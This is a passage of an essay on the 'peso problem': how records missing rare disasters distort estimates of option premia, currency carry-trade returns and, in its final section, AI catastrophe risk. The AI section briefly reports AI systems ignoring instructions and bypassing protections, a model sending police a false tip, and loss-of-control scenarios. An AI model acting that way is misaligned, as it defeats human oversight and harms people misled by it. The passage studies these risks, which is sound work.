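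A straddle combines a put with a call, an option that pays when the index rises above the strike. Because a straddle pays whichever way the index moves, its average return depends less on rare events than a put's does. Broadie and colleagues found that straddles lost significantly more than the Black–Scholes model predicts. The volatility implied by option prices averaged 17%, while actual volatility was 15%, so a buyer would lose roughly 12% of the purchase price on average. Either a premium for the risk of sudden jumps or an allowance for investors' uncertainty about volatility could explain these losses.

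Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, construct synthetic options by trading the index itself. For a synthetic put, the investor bets against the index and increases the bet as it falls. Returns on synthetic options can be calculated back to 1926, whereas monthly returns on traded options begin in August 1987. The two sets of returns have a correlation of more than 90%, and the synthetic options protected well against all the crashes of the past century.

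Dew-Becker and Giglio measure each option's alpha, the part of its average return that its exposure to the market doesn't explain. Traded options had strongly negative alphas until about 2010, so buyers paid more than that exposure justified. Since then, the alphas have been close to zero. Synthetic options did not have a negative alpha at any time in the century.

A missing crash can't easily explain this difference, because both kinds of option pay in a crash and both would look worse in a record without one. The exception is a crash too sudden for anyone to trade during it, when a traded put would still pay but a synthetic one would fail. Some of the old premium may have been for protection against such a crash.

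Dew-Becker and Giglio attribute the high price of traded options to the dealers who sold them. Dealers held a lot of crash risk and charged for it, while ordinary investors had difficulty selling options themselves. Trading later became easier, and after the financial crisis the options dealers had sold no longer consistently exposed them to large market moves. A peso problem does not predict this change in dealers' positions.

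If Dew-Becker and Giglio are right, put prices before about 2010 partly reflected constraints on dealers rather than shareholders' fears. Beason and Schreindorfer's sample runs from 1990 to 2018 in the draft, so their estimates may overstate how much shareholders disliked falls of 10% to 30%. Dew-Becker and Giglio's results don't support the disaster models either. They infer from synthetic options that shareholders never demanded high compensation for market downturns, but the disaster models work only if shareholders demand a great deal for the worst ones.

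### Inflation options and the surge of 2021

The same method applies to options on inflation, where the rare event recently occurred. *How Likely Is an Inflation Disaster?* (2026) uses these options to estimate the probability of persistently very high or very low inflation. It finds that it is crucial to adjust the usual calculation for inflation, the time horizon and risk.

Inflation itself changes what the payment will buy. Suppose people expect prices to rise by 2% a year for ten years. If they rise by 5% instead, a dollar paid at the end buys about a quarter less than expected. An option that pays only in that case will have a low price relative to its probability, so a simple estimate of that probability from its price will be too low. For an option that pays only if prices fall by 1% a year, the estimate will be too high, because a dollar will then buy about a third more than expected.

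The horizon matters because a short burst of inflation can raise the average over several years, but the study is about persistent inflation. The adjustment for risk converts the risk-neutral probability into the physical one.

With these adjustments, the study finds that earlier estimates had overstated the danger of deflation in the United States from 2011 to 2014. Persistent deflation did not follow, so without the adjustments, an economist might have concluded that investors had exaggerated the risk or that there was a peso problem. Some of the apparent fear came from how economists had converted prices into probabilities.

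High inflation did arrive, and in 2021–22 investors' expectations moved away from their previous level. They stabilized as central banks tightened policy, but the study finds that the episode of 2021–24 did lasting damage. Expectations shifted when inflation was already rising, so the shift does not show that option prices gave much warning. One episode also cannot show whether the probability implied by option prices before 2021 was correct. Any adjustment for risk also requires an estimate of how much more a dollar is worth to investors during an inflation disaster, and recent American history provides only one such disaster to base it on.

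## The currency carry trade

In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The trade has been profitable because high-interest currencies have not lost enough value to cancel the extra interest, a finding known as the forward premium puzzle. The trade resembles selling crash insurance, since it tends to make small gains for long periods and then lose a lot quickly. Traders can buy options that cap the loss, so economists can compare the trade's profits with and without the risk of a crash.

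Suppose a dollar costs 100 yen, a yen loan costs 0.5% a year and a dollar deposit pays 5.5%. A trader borrows 10 million yen, exchanges them for $100,000 and deposits the dollars for a year. At the end the trader has $105,500 and owes 10.05 million yen.

| Yen per dollar after a year | Cost of repaying the loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | $95,700 | $9,800 |
| 100 | $100,500 | $5,000 |
| 95.3 | $105,500 | 0 |
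| 85 | $118,200 | −$12,700 |

If the exchange rate does not move, the trader keeps the whole interest gap. A rise in the yen to 85 per dollar costs about two and a half years of such profits.

### Profits from 1976 to 2009

*Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) is the most direct study of whether a missing crash explains these profits. A later revision includes data up to July 2009. The study examines a strategy of betting equal amounts each month on up to 20 currencies against the dollar, borrowing a currency when its interest rate is lower than the dollar rate and lending it when its rate is higher.

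| February 1976 to July 2009 | Average return per year | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket of carry trades | 4.8% | 5.3% | −0.65 |
| Average single-currency trade | 4.9% | 11.4% | −0.23 |
| American shares, above the safe rate | 5.8% | 15.6% | −0.81 |

Negative skewness means that the most extreme returns tend to be losses. The basket's skewness has a standard error of 0.52, so it is not clearly different from zero. The basket earned almost as much as shares and was a third as volatile. It lost 8.9% in its worst month, March 1991, while shares lost 23.0% in theirs. In the financial crisis, an investor who reinvested everything in the trade lost 10.7% from peak to trough, compared with 51.6% for shares.

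Ordinary risk does not seem to explain the profits. They had no significant correlation with consumption growth, share returns or any of the other standard measures that Burnside and colleagues tried. A model that explains reasonably well why some American shares earn more than others predicted that the basket would return 0.15% a year, but it actually returned 4.8%.

A missing crash is unlikely to explain the profits through sampling error alone. If the true average return were zero and the crash would halve the basket's value, it would need a probability of 8.8% a year, and the chance of avoiding it for 33 and a half years would be less than 5%. A crash that wiped out the whole basket would still need a probability of 4.6% a year, and it is hard to imagine bets on 20 currencies all failing completely at once.

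Burnside and colleagues use "peso problem" in a broad sense that includes a premium for bearing the risk of a crash. They take their definition from the economist John Cochrane, who applies the term to any effect that small probabilities of large events have on empirical work.

### Capping the loss with options

Burnside and colleagues hedged the carry trade by adding an option to each position. The trader buys a put on a foreign currency when lending in it and a call when borrowing in it. The strike prices were close to current exchange rates, so the options covered almost any loss. The study's main options data cover six currencies from February 1987 to April 2009.

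| | Average return per year | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged trade | 3.0% | 6.2% | −0.71 |
| Hedged trade | 1.6% | 3.5% | +0.72 |

The difference between the two averages is not statistically significant. Trading costs on the options would reduce the hedged return to about 1.2%.

These averages imply a size for the missing loss. Let z be the unhedged trade's average profit in months without the rare event, and z′ its profit in the event. Let zH and h be the same two figures for the hedged trade. The event has probability p, and a dollar is then worth m times as much as in ordinary months. Neither trade requires any money at the start, so if prices are right, the value of its gains must equal the value of its losses:

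(1 − p)z + p·m·z′ = 0
(1 − p)zH + p·m·h = 0.

This version assumes that profits in ordinary months are unrelated to the value of a dollar. Dividing one equation by the other removes both p and m:

z′ = h × z / zH.

The cost of the options limits the hedged trade's loss, h, to about 1.05% in a month. If the missing event were a 30% loss on the unhedged trade, the hedged trade should therefore have earned only about 0.1% a year. It actually averaged 0.13% a month, more than half of the unhedged trade's 0.25%. With these averages, the formula gives a missing loss of only about 2%, with a range of 0.9% to 3.1% at two standard errors. Another set of options data gives 3.3% to 3.8%.

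A 2% loss is not rare for this trade, whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 1.8%. For such a small loss to justify the profits, it must come when people value money extremely highly. Burnside and colleagues take a disaster probability of 1.4% a year from research on falls in consumption, and find that a dollar must be worth 106 times as much as usual during the disaster. The version published in 2011 keeps this interpretation, describing the event as a time when money is highly valued rather than one of very large currency losses.

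### Doubts about the hundredfold dollar

With a relative risk aversion of 4, a dollar becomes 106 times as valuable only if consumption falls by 69%, which is worse than any fall in output in Barro's original count of disasters. With the risk aversion of 6.4 that Nakamura and colleagues needed to explain the equity premium, a fall of 52% is enough. The estimate of 106 has a standard error of 38, so a value of 30 is just within two standard errors. That value would require a fall of 57% with a risk aversion of 4, or 41% with 6.4. But the probability of 1.4% a year is for disasters of all sizes, and falls this large are much rarer.

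Burnside and colleagues tested the result on American shares. An investor who borrowed to buy shares earned 6.9% a year, but would have lost 4.8% a year if they had also bought puts with strikes at the current index level. From these returns they infer that, if the event occurred, shares would lose 19% and a dollar would be worth 82 times as much as usual. The estimate of 82 is encouragingly close to 106, but its standard error is 67, so it is also consistent with a much lower figure.

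Their argument also uses the hedged return in two ways that do not fit together well. After adjusting for standard measures of risk, they estimate an unexplained hedged return of 1.1% a year, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. They conclude that this return is not distinguishable from zero and count that as evidence that hedging removes the peso problem. But the hedged trade also loses a little in the event, so it must earn a positive risk-adjusted profit in other months. If that profit were zero, the formula would make the unhedged loss infinitely large, so their conclusion that the loss is small depends on the hedged profit being above zero.

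Even if the estimates are right, very little of the profit is sampling error. In a record without the event, the average profit is too high by p(z − z′), or about 0.03 percentage points a year out of 3.0. The remaining 99% would be a risk premium.

### How much of the profit pays for crash risk

Jurek (2014), in *Crash-neutral currency carry trades*, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. He finds that peso problems do not explain the carry trade's profits and that compensation for crash risk accounts for at most a third of them. The disagreement is partly about what the hedge removes.

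A put with its strike at the current exchange rate gains about half as much as the currency loses in a small move, so adding one to the trade removes the crash risk and about half of the ordinary risk. If investors demanded no premium for crash risk, this hedged trade should earn roughly half as much as the unhedged one. Burnside and colleagues' hedged trade earned slightly more than half. Doubling the hedged position would restore its ordinary risk and raise its return to 3.2%, compared with 3.0% for the unhedged trade. On this rough calculation, investors received no premium for crash risk.

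Jurek used puts with lower strikes, about 1.4 monthly standard deviations below the forward rate, or about 4% below it for a typical currency pair. He also increased each position to make up for the ordinary risk that the puts removed. His data cover the ten main currencies of rich countries from January 1999 to June 2012, and he gave larger weights to currencies whose interest rates were further from the average. The unhedged trade earned 5.6% a year and the hedged trade 5.3%.

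*Crash Risk in Currency Markets* (Farhi, Fraiberger, Gabaix and colleagues, 2015) fits a model with ordinary shocks and disasters to exchange rates and option prices. It attributes more than a third of the carry trade's risk premium in advanced countries to disaster risk.

| Estimate | Period | Share due to crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jurek, options on each currency pair | 1999–2012 | 4–10% |
| Jurek, same options after trading costs | 1999–2012 | 20–30% |
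| Jurek, equal weights and dollar options | 1999–2012 | Up to 27% |
| Farhi and colleagues, early version | 1996–2008 | About 25% |
| Farhi and colleagues, 2013 version | 1996–2011 | 46% |
| Farhi and colleagues, 2015 version | 1996–2014 | More than a third |

The choice of options explains some of the gap. A trader who borrows yen to lend Australian dollars can hedge with one option on the exchange rate between them. If the trader uses only options against the US dollar, the hedge takes two, and their prices also reflect the risk of US dollar movements that don't affect the trade. Jurek finds that using only US dollar options makes the estimated crash premium about 50% larger. Weighting the currencies equally, as Farhi and colleagues do, raises the estimate further.

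The model itself may explain some of what remains. Jurek objects that Farhi and colleagues treat every jump in a currency as part of a worldwide shock. Jumps that affect only one country then count towards the premium for worldwide disasters, even though investors can avoid most of the risk from such jumps by holding many currencies.

The sample period matters because investors changed their view of crash risk in 2008. Farhi and colleagues report that since the autumn of 2008, far out-of-the-money puts on high-interest currencies have cost much more than the corresponding calls. Their 25% estimate comes from a sample that ended in 2008, and their higher estimates include later years. In an earlier draft with data up to 2008, Jurek found that hedged returns were indistinguishable from zero once he removed the trade's overall exposure to the dollar. In the later data, his hedged trade outperformed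 the unhedged one during the autumn of 2008 and recovered nearly a decade of option costs.

Jurek's hedged trade, however, lost nearly 35% in 2008, about as much as the unhedged trade. When currencies became more volatile, his method chose strikes further from current prices, so the puts did not cover a long series of moderately bad months. This is consistent with his definition of a crash as a fall that is large relative to the volatility investors expect, though an investor worried about losing a third of their money would probably define a crash differently.

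Jurek's results also suggest a connection with stock market crashes that Burnside and colleagues did not find. His carry trade tended to lose money when a strategy of selling puts on American shares did, and once he allowed for this, it had no unexplained profit. The puzzle may then be why selling puts is so profitable, and those profits could themselves be inflated by crashes missing from the record. Daniel, Hodrick and Lu (2014), in *The Carry Trade*, found that the unexplained profits come from the trade's exposure to the dollar, which has little skewness and so looks least like a bet against crashes. This is evidence against the crash explanation.

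### A century of pounds and dollars

A longer record can include the crashes that these samples may lack. Corsetti and Marin (2020), in *A Century of Arbitrage and Disaster Risk Pricing*, studied the pound and the dollar from 1920 to 2016, using three-month and ten-year interest rates. With the three-month rates, they estimated the forward premium regression repeatedly over five-year windows.

In normal times the slope was at or below zero, which is the usual puzzle. In the crises of the 1930s, the early to mid-1990s and the years after 2007, it became positive and rose above 1. The high-interest currency then fell by more than its extra interest, so the carry trade lost money. The puzzle reversed when the feared event arrived, as the peso explanation predicts.

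The size of the slope is a poor measure of the losses because British and American short-term rates were close together in the 1930s and after 2007, so even a modest currency movement was large relative to the interest gap. Corsetti and Marin also don't give an average return for the whole century that would show how much of the earlier profit was lost in the crises. They say the trade was profitable on average over short and medium horizons, which suggests a risk premium as well as a sampling error.

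Over ten-year horizons, the slope was much closer to 1 and yearly profits were small. Corsetti and Marin explain this with a disaster probability that sometimes rises and then gradually falls. An investor who lends for three months during an anxious period wants compensation for the current danger, while one who lends for ten years cares more about the average danger, which is lower. The choice of sample may also contribute, because most of the thirty-year windows they used for the long rates include at least one of the three crises.

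Three crises are still too few to estimate their frequency well. The record covers about 70 years, excluding the decades of fixed exchange rates and capital controls after the Second World War. At 95% confidence, the rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12.5% a year. The evidence also comes from a single pair of currencies, and both countries had working financial markets throughout.

Farhi and colleagues, cited by Corsetti and Marin, found that the disaster probability implied by currency options was close to zero from 1996 until 2007, then fluctuated widely and at times exceeded 25%. This poses a problem for the peso explanation, because if investors hardly feared a crash before 2007, their profits in those years cannot have been compensation for fearing one. They may have underestimated the danger, but in that case the crash was missing from both their forecasts and the sample.

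### The franc in 2015 and the yen in 2024

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. Someone who borrowed francs to lend euros took little apparent risk while the promise held, but earned less than 2% over more than three years because both interest rates were very low. On 15 January 2015 the bank abandoned the limit, and within the day the euro fell to about one franc. The lender lost about a sixth of the position, more than eight times the interest earned. Given a loss of that size, the interest gap was enough to compensate for at most about a 3% chance of abandonment each year.

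This episode closely resembles the Mexican devaluation, except that the borrowed currency rose, but it hardly affected a diversified trade. Dollar interest rates were slightly above those on both the franc and the euro, so a basket like Burnside and colleagues' would have borrowed both currencies and lent dollars. Over the whole of January 2015, the dollar lost about 7% against the franc and gained about 7% against the euro, so the two positions roughly cancelled out.

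The yen's rise in 2024 caused a more typical carry trade loss. Dollar interest rates were more than five percentage points above Japanese ones, and the dollar had climbed to about 162 yen by early July. The Bank of Japan raised its interest rate on 31 July, and weak American employment figures followed two days later. By 5 August the dollar had fallen to about 142 yen, a loss of 12% in roughly a month. At the interest rates of the time, a carry trader would have needed more than two years to earn that much.

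How bad this was depended on when the trader had started:

| Start of the trade | Yen per dollar at the start | Currency gain or loss by 5 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of 2021 | 103 | +38% |
| Beginning of 2024 | 141 | About zero |
| Early July 2024 | 162 | −12% |

Traders who had started in 2021 still had large profits, even before counting interest. Those who had started in January 2024 kept only about seven months of interest. By the end of the year the dollar had recovered to about 157 yen, so a trader who had started at the July peak and could afford to wait had nearly broken even.

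Many carry traders cannot wait out losses because they trade with borrowed money. When they lose, lenders may demand repayment or more collateral, which forces them to buy back the currency they borrowed and raises its value further. Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen attribute the negative skewness of carry trade returns to this sudden unwinding of positions. They find that losses reduce the risk of another crash but raise the price of options that insure against one. Estimates of crash risk based on option prices may therefore be too high just after a crash and too low after a long run of profits.

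Neither shock was large enough to change the long-run average return much. Adding one month with a 10% loss, worse than any in Burnside and colleagues' 402-month record, would have lowered the average from 4.8% to about 4.5% a year. The two episodes are also a poor test of their explanation. U.S. consumption did not collapse in 2015 or 2024, so an extra dollar was probably worth little more than usual when the currencies moved.

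## AI incident records without a catastrophe

When a record lacked a currency crash or a depression, economists could look for evidence about such events in other countries, earlier centuries or option prices. People who judge the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) from its record have much less evidence. Chatbots came into wide use only after OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the four years since, news outlets and databases have reported thousands of harms involving AI, but apparently no catastrophe.

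### A threshold from Californian law

Counting catastrophes requires a definition, preferably one chosen without the answer in mind. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and is archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

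The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Legislators lowered the threshold while drafting the bill, from the 100 people given in an earlier analysis by the California State Assembly to 50. No event reported by mid-November 2026 clearly meets the definition with either number. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists episodes that companies and researchers disclosed in the autumn, such as a false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, but none comes close to meeting the definition. In one large fraud in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, a Taiwanese gang allegedly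 used voice-changing software to cheat more than 20,000 people out of about $28 million, less than 3% of the law's monetary threshold.

Some events are harder to classify. On 13 November 2026 the US aviation authority halted all departures for more than four hours, three days after an AI traffic tool reached all its regions. *The AI Edge* (2026), a daily news digest from AI Edge Briefing, reports that officials and the tool's vendor denied any connection, and that nobody had published a root cause.

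The most serious doubtful case is military. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review of new entries in the AI Incident Database, lists a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 that reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the strike may fall outside the definition regardless of the death toll or the system's role. A count that included every deadly use of AI in war might be above zero.

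The law's definition of a frontier model also makes the clean record a little shorter than the full four years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the law's threshold. For at least the first year after ChatGPT's release, there was probably no frontier model, as the law defines it, that could have caused a catastrophe.

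### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI. Members of the public submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors turn them into numbered incidents. The highest incident number on its front page in mid-November 2026 was 1828. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for all of 2024.

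Most of these incidents are small compared with the legal threshold. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) summarises an analysis of the 346 incidents that the database recorded in 2025. Of these, 179 involved deepfakes, which are synthetic voices, videos or images that impersonate someone, and 37 involved violent or unsafe content. Some of those 37 had terrible consequences for individuals, including deaths by suicide.

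The number of new entries depends partly on what the editors look for. Atherton counts 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports of fake videos around its election had led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through older cases. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

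Entries can also arrive years late. The same batch includes a February 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated an earthquake in Turkey and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* therefore warns that the totals for past years keep changing, and that the database probably undercounts incidents because it relies on public media reports.

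The OECD runs a much larger monitor, which software compiles from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could lead to harm. The models then check individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among those articles.

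The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were from 14 September 2026. The total had fallen to about 17,048 by the time it included an entry from 16 September, and the OECD gave no reason for the drop. Many entries are warnings, such as a bank chief's remarks about possible job cuts and a dispute over whether AI could make Bitcoin crash. Calls for caution can also raise the count. The monitor recorded two hazards when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development on 12 September.

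More specialised lists have the same limitation. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used or probably used AI, 177 of them in 2026. It describes these figures as counts of what people noticed and wrote up. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' posts about AI systems that defy instructions, found more than 1,600 cases in 2026. Most caused no serious harm, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026), a Croatian news report.

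Companies may know of events that never reach these lists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from accidents. It compares AI with nine safety-critical industries, eight of which also have other reporting systems. SB 53 now requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the state must publish anonymized summaries each year.

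### From small harms to large ones

Even a complete count of small harms would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that each of the 346 incidents of 2025 cost at least $10,000, and that losses follow a power law with exponent α. A loss of $1 billion is 100,000 times the minimum, so the expected number of catastrophes a year is 346 × 100,000^(−α):

| Exponent (α) | Catastrophes expected per year | Average wait |
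|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 11 months |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 16 years |
| 1 | 0.0035 | 290 years |
| 1.5 | 0.00001 | 91,000 years |

Doubling the number of incidents would halve each wait. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.75 would divide the wait by about 18, and the incident count contains no information about the exponent.

The sizes of the incidents do give some information about the risk of a catastrophe. Reported losses include $15,000, which a woman in Florida paid to scammers who had cloned her daughter's voice, and $25.6 million in a fraud that Wei and Heim mention. But journalists are more likely to report large frauds than small ones, which makes large losses look more common than they are. Extrapolating from frauds to catastrophes also assumes that one power law covers both, which is doubtful because even an unusually bad voice-cloning scam does not turn into an epidemic. More than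 half of the incidents of 2025 involved deepfakes, and without them we could learn just as much from the database about biological weapons.

### What four clean years exclude

The rule of three's bound, 3/T, does not depend on small harms. Four years without a catastrophe exclude rates above 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year would be 53%, so the bound still allows for an extremely dangerous technology.

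The bound also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely when models become more capable and more people use them every year. If the rate doubles each year, the latest year counts in full, the year before counts as half a year, and the two before that count as a quarter and an eighth. The four years then add up to only 1.9 years at the latest rate, and the bound rises to 1.6 catastrophes a year.

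| Change in the rate each year | What four clean years are worth at the latest rate | Highest latest rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 15 years | 0.2 a year |
| Stays constant | 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| Doubles | 1.9 years | 1.6 a year |
| Triples | 1.5 years | 2.0 a year |

If the rate doubles smoothly instead of in yearly steps, four years are equivalent to 1.35 years at the final rate, and the bound is 2.2 a year. A longer record would barely lower the bound. With yearly doubling, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so no clean record, however long, could bring the bound on the latest rate below 1.5 a year.

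The rate could also have fallen as developers added safeguards and governments started to pay attention. In that case each older year counts for more than the latest one, and the bound is much tighter. The incident record does not show which row of the table is right.

These bounds assume that people would recognise AI's role in a catastrophe. They would certainly notice 50 deaths, but they might not learn that the attacker had used a chatbot to plan them if the attacker never said so. If only half of such catastrophes were identified as AI-related, four years with none recorded would count as two, and the bound for a constant rate would be 1.5 catastrophes a year.

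### How much a clean record should change a belief

A weak bound is not the same as no evidence. Suppose someone in November 2022 thought a yearly catastrophe probability of 20% was exactly as likely as one of 0.5%. Four clean years have a 41% chance of happening if the probability is 20%, and a 98% chance if it is 0.5%. By Bayes' rule, this person should now give the higher figure a probability of

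0.41 / (0.41 + 0.98) = 29%.

The average of the two yearly probabilities, weighted by belief, drops from 10.3% to 6.2%. That is a substantial revision. The same person would have learned much less about a smaller danger:

| Yearly probability, compared with 0.5% | Chance of four clean years | Belief in it after four clean years | Clean years needed to reduce belief to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 3 |
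| 20% | 41% | 29% | 10 |
| 10% | 66% | 40% | 22 |
| 5% | 81% | 45% | 47 |
| 1% | 96% | 49% | 436 |

All rows in the table start from even odds. The record almost rules out a forecast of one catastrophe every two years, but it barely weakens a forecast of one every twenty. Most people would consider that second rate, a 5% risk each year, intolerable in any other industry.

A record without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence of safety if the danger has been rising. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe started at 2.5% and doubled each year to reach 20% in the fourth, the chance of four years without one was 67%. Suppose an observer initially thought this path was as likely as one that also doubled each year but reached only 0.5%. After four years without a catastrophe, the observer should still give the higher path a 40% probability, down from 50%.

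A clean record can be much weaker evidence than a single disaster, as the American space shuttle shows. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. If the engineers were right, 24 safe launches had a 79% chance of happening, so the clean record favoured the managers' figure by only 1.3 to 1. The loss of *Challenger* on the 25th launch favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1.

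### Driverless cars and countable miles

A clean record is more useful when people can measure the exposure, which is the time, use or distance over which the event could have happened. Driverless cars are the best example in AI. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far these cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to travel 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

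Driving 275 million miles without a death is a demanding test even for a very safe fleet. Driverless cars five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance.

Driving 275 million miles now looks feasible. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. At two million miles a week, it would reach 275 million early in 2027, or sooner if the fleet kept growing. Even if nobody had died in the first 127 million miles, the record would have ruled out only death rates above 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate.

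Waymo's record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes involving drivers who were not at fault. A researcher comparing the two rates has to include such crashes in both or exclude them from both.

Crashes cause many more injuries than deaths, so injuries provide evidence sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano et al., 2025) found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than expected from human drivers in the same places. Waymo employees wrote the study, but it relies on crash reports that companies must file with the government. Injury rates help to estimate death rates because fatal and non-fatal crashes have similar causes, and a century of driving has shown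 roughly how many injuries there are for each death. Nobody knows of a similar ratio between deepfake scams and biological attacks.

Even these miles may not describe next year's cars. A robotaxi company changes its software regularly, and strictly speaking each version is a different driving system. At two million miles a week, the latest month alone provides about nine million miles, and a month without a death excludes only death rates more than 30 times the human rate. Few engineers would discard all the earlier miles, since most of the software carries over, but how much to discount them is an engineering judgement that can't be made from the mileage alone.

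The same problem arises in new settings. Atherton's list includes a Waymo that entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and others that drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Millions of miles on dry city streets provide little evidence about either danger. In Toyooka, Japan, a driverless bus hit a stone wall while avoiding an oncoming vehicle, and the city suspended the trial service, which had only just begun.

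For general-purpose models, nobody knows what the equivalent of a mile driven would be. It could be a conversation, an hour of unsupervised work, or an attempt by someone who wants to build a weapon. New versions also matter more than they do for robotaxis, because a new language model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, whereas new robotaxi software is supposed to do the same job better. If a model first becomes capable of designing a dangerous virus next year, the earlier years without a catastrophe were not years of exposure to that danger.

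### How far the comparison with the peso holds

No published work appears to apply the term "peso problem" to AI incident records, so any comparison is an analogy, based on similar arithmetic. If a $10 billion catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss, but none of that appears in the record of a year without a catastrophe. An insurer who set premiums from such years would charge $200 million a year too little, just as a researcher who studied the peso before 1976 would have overstated the return on Mexican deposits.

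The AI record is harder to interpret than the peso record. The risk that Mexico's government would abandon its exchange rate rose and fell with elections and the central bank's reserves, but it was the same kind of risk in 1975 as in 1955. Investors also knew roughly what a devaluation would do, because Mexico and many other countries had devalued before. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency or the size of the loss.

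Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide losses of control over AI into three degrees of severity. The mildest covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, the next covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and the last covers human extinction. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence applies here.

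AI systems are also less independent of one another than they look. A company may run millions of copies of one model at once, and they all share its weaknesses. If each conversation were a separate trial, a million safe ones would exclude a risk above 3 in a million per conversation. But suppose the model fails only when something happens that affects every copy, such as a new kind of cyberattack, and this happens about once a year. A year of use is then a single trial, however many conversations it contains. Barro's count of economic disasters had the same problem, since 47 of his 60 cases came from three global shocks.

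The discount on peso futures in Chicago implied that the probability of a devaluation was about 6% a year, subject to assumptions about the size of the fall and the risk premium. No market of similar depth trades a contract that pays out on an AI catastrophe, so there is no comparable price from which to estimate its probability.

The most important difference is that nobody has shown that they know the odds of an AI catastrophe, whereas investors in a true peso problem judge the odds correctly and only the later researcher is misled. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the likelihood of the scenarios they classify, and Price acknowledges that major figures are on both sides of the debate. The clean record may make the danger look too small, but the people who worried about it could still have overestimated or underestimated it.

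### The case for being reassured

The case for finding the clean record reassuring is stronger than the 3/T bound suggests. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots, and some certainly wanted to do harm. If an ordinary user with bad intentions could easily cause a catastrophe with the models of 2023 or 2024, somebody would probably have done so by now. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore good evidence that those models don't make one easy for such a user to cause. Because the models are still available, each further year of heavy use without one strengthens that evidence.

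Defences against misuse may also be improving. The OECD's monitor includes a report that Anthropic, another AI company, blocked attempts to use its models for biological weapons and missile guidance. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with the optimistic view that safeguards stopped these dangers, and with the pessimistic view that the attempts show how many people are trying and that a company can report only the attempts it detects.

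The optimist's best point is that anyone whose prediction of catastrophe has failed can use the excuse that the record is too short. A critic of rare-disaster models in finance would find this excuse familiar. A forecaster can guard against this by stating a probability before the record begins, lowering it after each year without a catastrophe by the amount that Bayes' rule requires, and giving reasons for it that do not depend on the missing event.

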